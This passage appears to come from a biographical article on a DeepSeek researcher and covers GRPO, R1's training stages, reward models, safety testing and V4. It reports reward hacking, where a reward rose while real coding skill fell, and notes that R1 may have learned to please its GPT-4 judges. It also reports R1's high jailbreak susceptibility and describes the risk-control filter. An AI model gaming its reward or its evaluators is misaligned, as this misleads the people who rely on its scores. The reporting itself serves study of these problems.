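| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 52.9% | 86.0% |

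No open model had previously passed 50% on MATH. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 60.9%. GRPO added about five points on MATH, half as much as supervised fine-tuning. It also improved the Chinese results, although its training questions were all in English. The model remained weak at geometry, and in a trial run it could not handle problems about triangles and ellipses.

The experiments compared GRPO with simpler methods that fine-tune a model on its own correct answers, and GRPO did better. The experiments did not include PPO, so the paper's argument for GRPO over PPO is that GRPO needs fewer computing resources, not that it is more accurate.

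The team also examined what reinforcement learning had changed. When the model answered a question many times, its most common answer was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not rise. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve new ones. Shao and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had reused questions from supervised fine-tuning.

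These scores were out of date about a year later, when DeepSeek-R1 reached 97.3% on a 500-problem version of MATH. GRPO has outlasted the model it was made for. DeepSeek still lists it in the post-training of V4, and *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026), which proposes alternatives to the drift penalty, cites several variants, including TreeRPO and Multi-Layer GRPO.

### Who devised GRPO

Wu's homepage says that "my team pioneered" GRPO. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits Junxiao Song with proposing the algorithm and writing the first implementation, and Peiyi Wang and Runxin Xu with later refining it. Zhibin Gou then improved its performance by proposing a much wider clipping range. The paper credits Wu with other work but does not mention Wu in connection with GRPO.

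Song's former doctoral adviser, Palomar (2025), also credited him with proposing GRPO in a January 2025 post, *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*. The post adds little evidence because it closely matches a profile on the same website, *Junxiao Song*, which DeepSeek-R1 helped to write, according to a footnote there. The R1 paper is much better evidence because it comes from the company itself and Song, Wang, Xu and Wu are among its authors.

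DeepSeekMath uses an asterisk to mark four people as main contributors, Zhihong Shao, Peiyi Wang, Qihao Zhu and Daya Guo. Wu has no asterisk, but neither do Song and Xu, so its absence is weak evidence that Wu did little.

The homepage and the R1 paper could both be right if Song, or at least Wang and Xu, belonged to Wu's team, because the homepage credits a team while the paper names individuals. No public source shows who was in the team in early 2024 or whether Wu led it then. The division of work on R1 partly supports this reading. Wang and Xu, who refined GRPO, worked with Wu on general tasks and on reasoning outside mathematics and code, which resembles the remit of the LLM Alignment Team. Song, who proposed GRPO, was in the mathematics group and has no documented link to Wu's area. Unless Song was also in the team, "pioneered" is a generous word for its role.

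The homepage also lists GRPO among Wu's "selected contributions". Wu co-wrote DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced it, but has a clearer connection to the paper's reward model. The team trained that model by following the method of Math-Shepherd, an earlier paper by Peiyi Wang, Wu and others on checking mathematical reasoning.

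## DeepSeek-R1 and later work, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The revised R1 paper is the best evidence of what Wu does at the company. It lists Wu among 18 core contributors and, unlike the DeepSeek-V3 report, describes what they did.

*DeepSeek-R1* credits Wu, Peiyi Wang, Ruoyu Zhang and Runxin Xu with leading the work on general tasks and on reasoning outside mathematics and code, which covered data, rewards and evaluation. It also credits Wu and Zhuoshu Li with leading the data labelling for the whole project. Others oversaw the final phase of training.

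On the homepage, Wu also credits "my team" with R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. According to the paper, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo created it, contributing equally. As with GRPO, both accounts can be right only if the people named belonged to Wu's team. Wang, who soon afterwards also worked with Wu on reward models, may well have been a member, but the evidence for Guo is weaker. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists only DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as corresponding author, a role Wu often had at Microsoft.

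### R1-Zero

Wang and Guo's experiment skipped supervised fine-tuning, which would have shown the model examples of reasoning, and applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3's base model. The model answered each question 16 times, and GRPO compared the answers. Fixed rules gave points for a correct result and for keeping the reasoning in a separate, marked section.

The model's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper also compares GRPO with the older PPO, which DeepSeekMath had not done. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

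However, R1-Zero was a poor chatbot. It mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. Turning it into R1 therefore depended heavily on labelled data and general tasks, the two areas Wu helped lead.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages.

1. **Cold start.** The team fine-tuned the V3 base model on thousands of worked solutions.
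2. **Reasoning.** Reinforcement learning followed, mostly with fixed rules. An extra reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced coding performance.
3. **A larger set of examples.** The team went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, many of them written by the model from the second stage.
4. **Reasoning and general tasks.** The last round of reinforcement learning combined fixed rules with reward models.

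Training R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, including the time spent creating training examples. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. This excludes the cost of training the base model.

For the cold start, R1-Zero generated several solutions to each problem, and the team kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model used their versions as examples to produce more, and people checked the results. As a result, R1 tends to reason in the first person. DeepSeek chose this style because users found it more engaging, but acknowledged that it might lead them to trust the model too much. It also cautioned that the style mainly reflects DeepSeek's design and is not evidence of human-like intelligence.

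About 600,000 of the examples in the third stage were reasoning problems. The model answered each several times, and the team kept only the correct answers. Where no rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. The other 200,000 examples included writing, factual questions and translation. For some of these, V3 wrote out its reasoning before the answer, and annotators verified the results. Nearly all the examples were a single question and answer, which DeepSeek thought might limit R1 in longer conversations, the subject of Wu's doctorate.

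### Rewards for general tasks

The last stage used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. To train the helpfulness model, the team had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, because a model may favour whichever answer it reads first. The team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure that winning and losing answers were of similar length, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

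DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts, each with a response labelled safe or unsafe. The model scored the reasoning as well as the answer, because the reasoning may also contain harmful material. DeepSeek classed each general question as either helpfulness or safety, and only the matching model scored the response.

The table shows how the model changed from stage to stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
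|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (harder open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

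The last stage brought by far the largest gains on open-ended requests since the cold start. However, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard both use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and the helpfulness model was trained on V3's judgments, which V3 made using ArenaHard's instructions. R1 was therefore trained on something close to the test, and part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that model judges rate highly.

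A week after its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. That ranking adjusts for style, such as length and formatting.

This stage ran for 1,700 steps, but the team used general questions and the reward models only in the last 400. Longer training with the reward models risked reward hacking, in which a model gives answers that the reward model scores too highly. In one run, the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied on labelled examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, so the labelling that Wu co-led mattered most for these tasks.

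### Safety

The responsibilities of Wu's team include safety, and the general tasks Wu helped lead on R1 included 12,000 safety questions. The R1 paper does not credit its safety findings to anyone by name. It rates R1 as moderately safe on its own, comparable to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much safer with DeepSeek's risk-control system. That system uses a keyword list to flag suspicious conversations, which DeepSeek-V3 then reviews against eleven written standards to decide whether to withdraw the answer.

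DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects ranging from discrimination to drug trafficking. It then combined questions from the set with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. GPT-4o classified the answers.

| System | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
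|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

"Moderate" fairly describes the safety of R1's answers to plain questions, but without an outside filter R1 had very little resistance to jailbreaks. V3, which has the same base model, resisted them much better, so the difference probably arose in post-training. The comparison with other companies' models is somewhat unfair to R1, because those models were tested with their companies' outside filters. But R1's weights are public, and anyone who runs a copy has no filter unless they add one, as DeepSeek recommends. DeepSeek also warned that further fine-tuning could remove the model's built-in protections, and that better reasoning could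 make dangerous plans more workable.

The paper also includes results from HELM, a testing platform at Stanford University. In April 2025, HELM's scores for R1 on four public safety tests ranged from 95.3% to 97.5%, close to those of its competitors. DeepSeek itself ran another test, HarmBench, on which R1 scored 35.0% without risk control and 89.3% with it. DeepSeek attributed the low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of copyrighted songs.

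### A reward model that explains its scores

In April 2025 Wu returned to the problem of scoring answers that no rule can check, which had limited R1's last stage. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to write out its reasons before giving a score. Wu is the last of the eight authors, a position that often goes to the supervisor. The first author, Zijun Liu of Tsinghua University, was an intern at DeepSeek and shares credit equally with Peiyi Wang.

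An ordinary reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. The new model, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes principles suited to the question. It then critiques each answer against them and gives each a score from 1 to 10. A second run may produce different principles and scores, so combining several runs is worthwhile.

Good principles improved accuracy in a preliminary experiment. On a set of difficult chat questions, Google's Gemma-2-27B identified the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it generated itself, and 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o that had already led to correct verdicts.

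The team therefore trained Gemma to write better ones. It started with supervised fine-tuning on judgments that had picked the right answer, leaving out most of the questions that were too easy. Reinforcement learning with GRPO came next, with the reward

r = +1 if the best answer scores higher than every other answer, and −1 otherwise.

If the first of three answers is the best, scores of 8, 6 and 5 earn +1, but 8, 8 and 5 earn −1 because of the tie. If there is only one answer, its score has to match the label exactly.

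To combine k runs, the team adds up the scores for each answer:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₖ.

A second, ordinary reward model can first discard the less reliable runs. In an invented example, four runs give answer A scores of 7, 6, 8 and 5, and answer B scores of 7, 8, 5 and 9. B wins 29 to 26 on total score. If the second model keeps only the first and third runs, A wins 15 to 12.

The table gives average accuracy at picking the best answer on four sets of test questions.

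| Judge | Average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, also built on Gemma | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 69.9 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs with the weaker half discarded | 72.8 |

Most of the benefit came from the first eight runs, which with filtering already scored 72.0. On one test set, adding up the results of 32 runs did about as well as training a model roughly 25 times larger, with 671 billion parameters. R1 did poorly as a judge, so long reasoning was not enough to make a model good at judging.

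The method was slow, and on questions with checkable answers DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2 at its best, below the ordinary reward model's 66.7. Liu and colleagues tested their model as a judge and left its use in training a chatbot to future work, so their results do not show whether it would resist reward hacking.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek used this type of reward model to train V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists Wu under "Research & Engineering", where names are again in alphabetical order without individual tasks. A direct link to Wu's paper is likely, but it is unconfirmed because *DeepSeek-V4* does not cite Liu and colleagues where it introduces the reward model.

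V4's post-training began with separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, each trained with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced ordinary reward models with the model in training, which scored answers against written criteria. Reinforcement learning improved its scoring along with its answers. DeepSeek says this made scoring highly robust and required few human labels, but gives no figures to support this. A model that scores its own answers could miss its own mistakes.

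DeepSeek then merged more than ten experts into one model by on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used for the previous version, V3.2. The final model, the student, writes its own answers, and training brings its probabilities for each next token closer to those of the experts. It minimises

L = Σᵢ wᵢ D(student ‖ expertᵢ), where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

The weight wᵢ reflects the importance of expert i, and D sums over all possible next tokens. With only two possible tokens, D is about 0.51 if the student gives each a probability of 50% and the expert gives them 90% and 10%. D falls to about 0.04 if the student moves to 80% and 20%.

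DeepSeek's own tests covered two areas that Wu lists among his team's responsibilities, but they did not measure the team's contribution separately. On 956 search questions, V4-Pro, the larger version, beat V3.2 in 28.1% of cases, lost in 10.4% and tied in the rest. In Chinese business writing, it won 65% of 1,349 comparisons with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Who stayed at DeepSeek

Neither the V3 report nor the V4 report marks Wu as having left, and Wu's homepage still listed the DeepSeek job as current in late November 2026. All 18 of R1's core contributors, including Wu, appear in the V4 list, and only Daya Guo and Haowei Zhang are marked as departed.

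*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) counts 223 authors across five major DeepSeek papers, only 31 of whom appear on all five. Wu is not among the 31, and neither are nine other core contributors to R1. Wu is an author of the V3 and R1 papers, so Wu's name must be missing from at least one of the other three, which cover V1, V2 and the programming model DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Wu does not claim to have worked on the programming model, so this absence does not contradict Wu's homepage.

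The group of 31 has also been stable. Thirty of them are on the V4 list, though three of those had left. The missing person is Fuli Luo, whom the R1 paper had already marked as departed. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart added V3.2 and V4, bringing the total to 356 authors, and again reported 31 people on every paper. These cannot be the same 31 people, because Luo is not on the V4 list.

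### Public statements

Wu has said little in public about the purpose or risks of this work. According to Wu's homepage, Wu's main goal is to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) "through scaling laws and reinforcement learning". Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers add data, parameters and computing power.

Wu has no known interviews, talks or posts on AI risk or governance. The closest thing is the ethics statement in the reward-modelling paper, which Wu wrote with seven co-authors. In it, Liu and colleagues warn that automatically written principles could amplify biases in the training data. They favour keeping people involved in oversight and using tools such as theirs to extend how much people can supervise.
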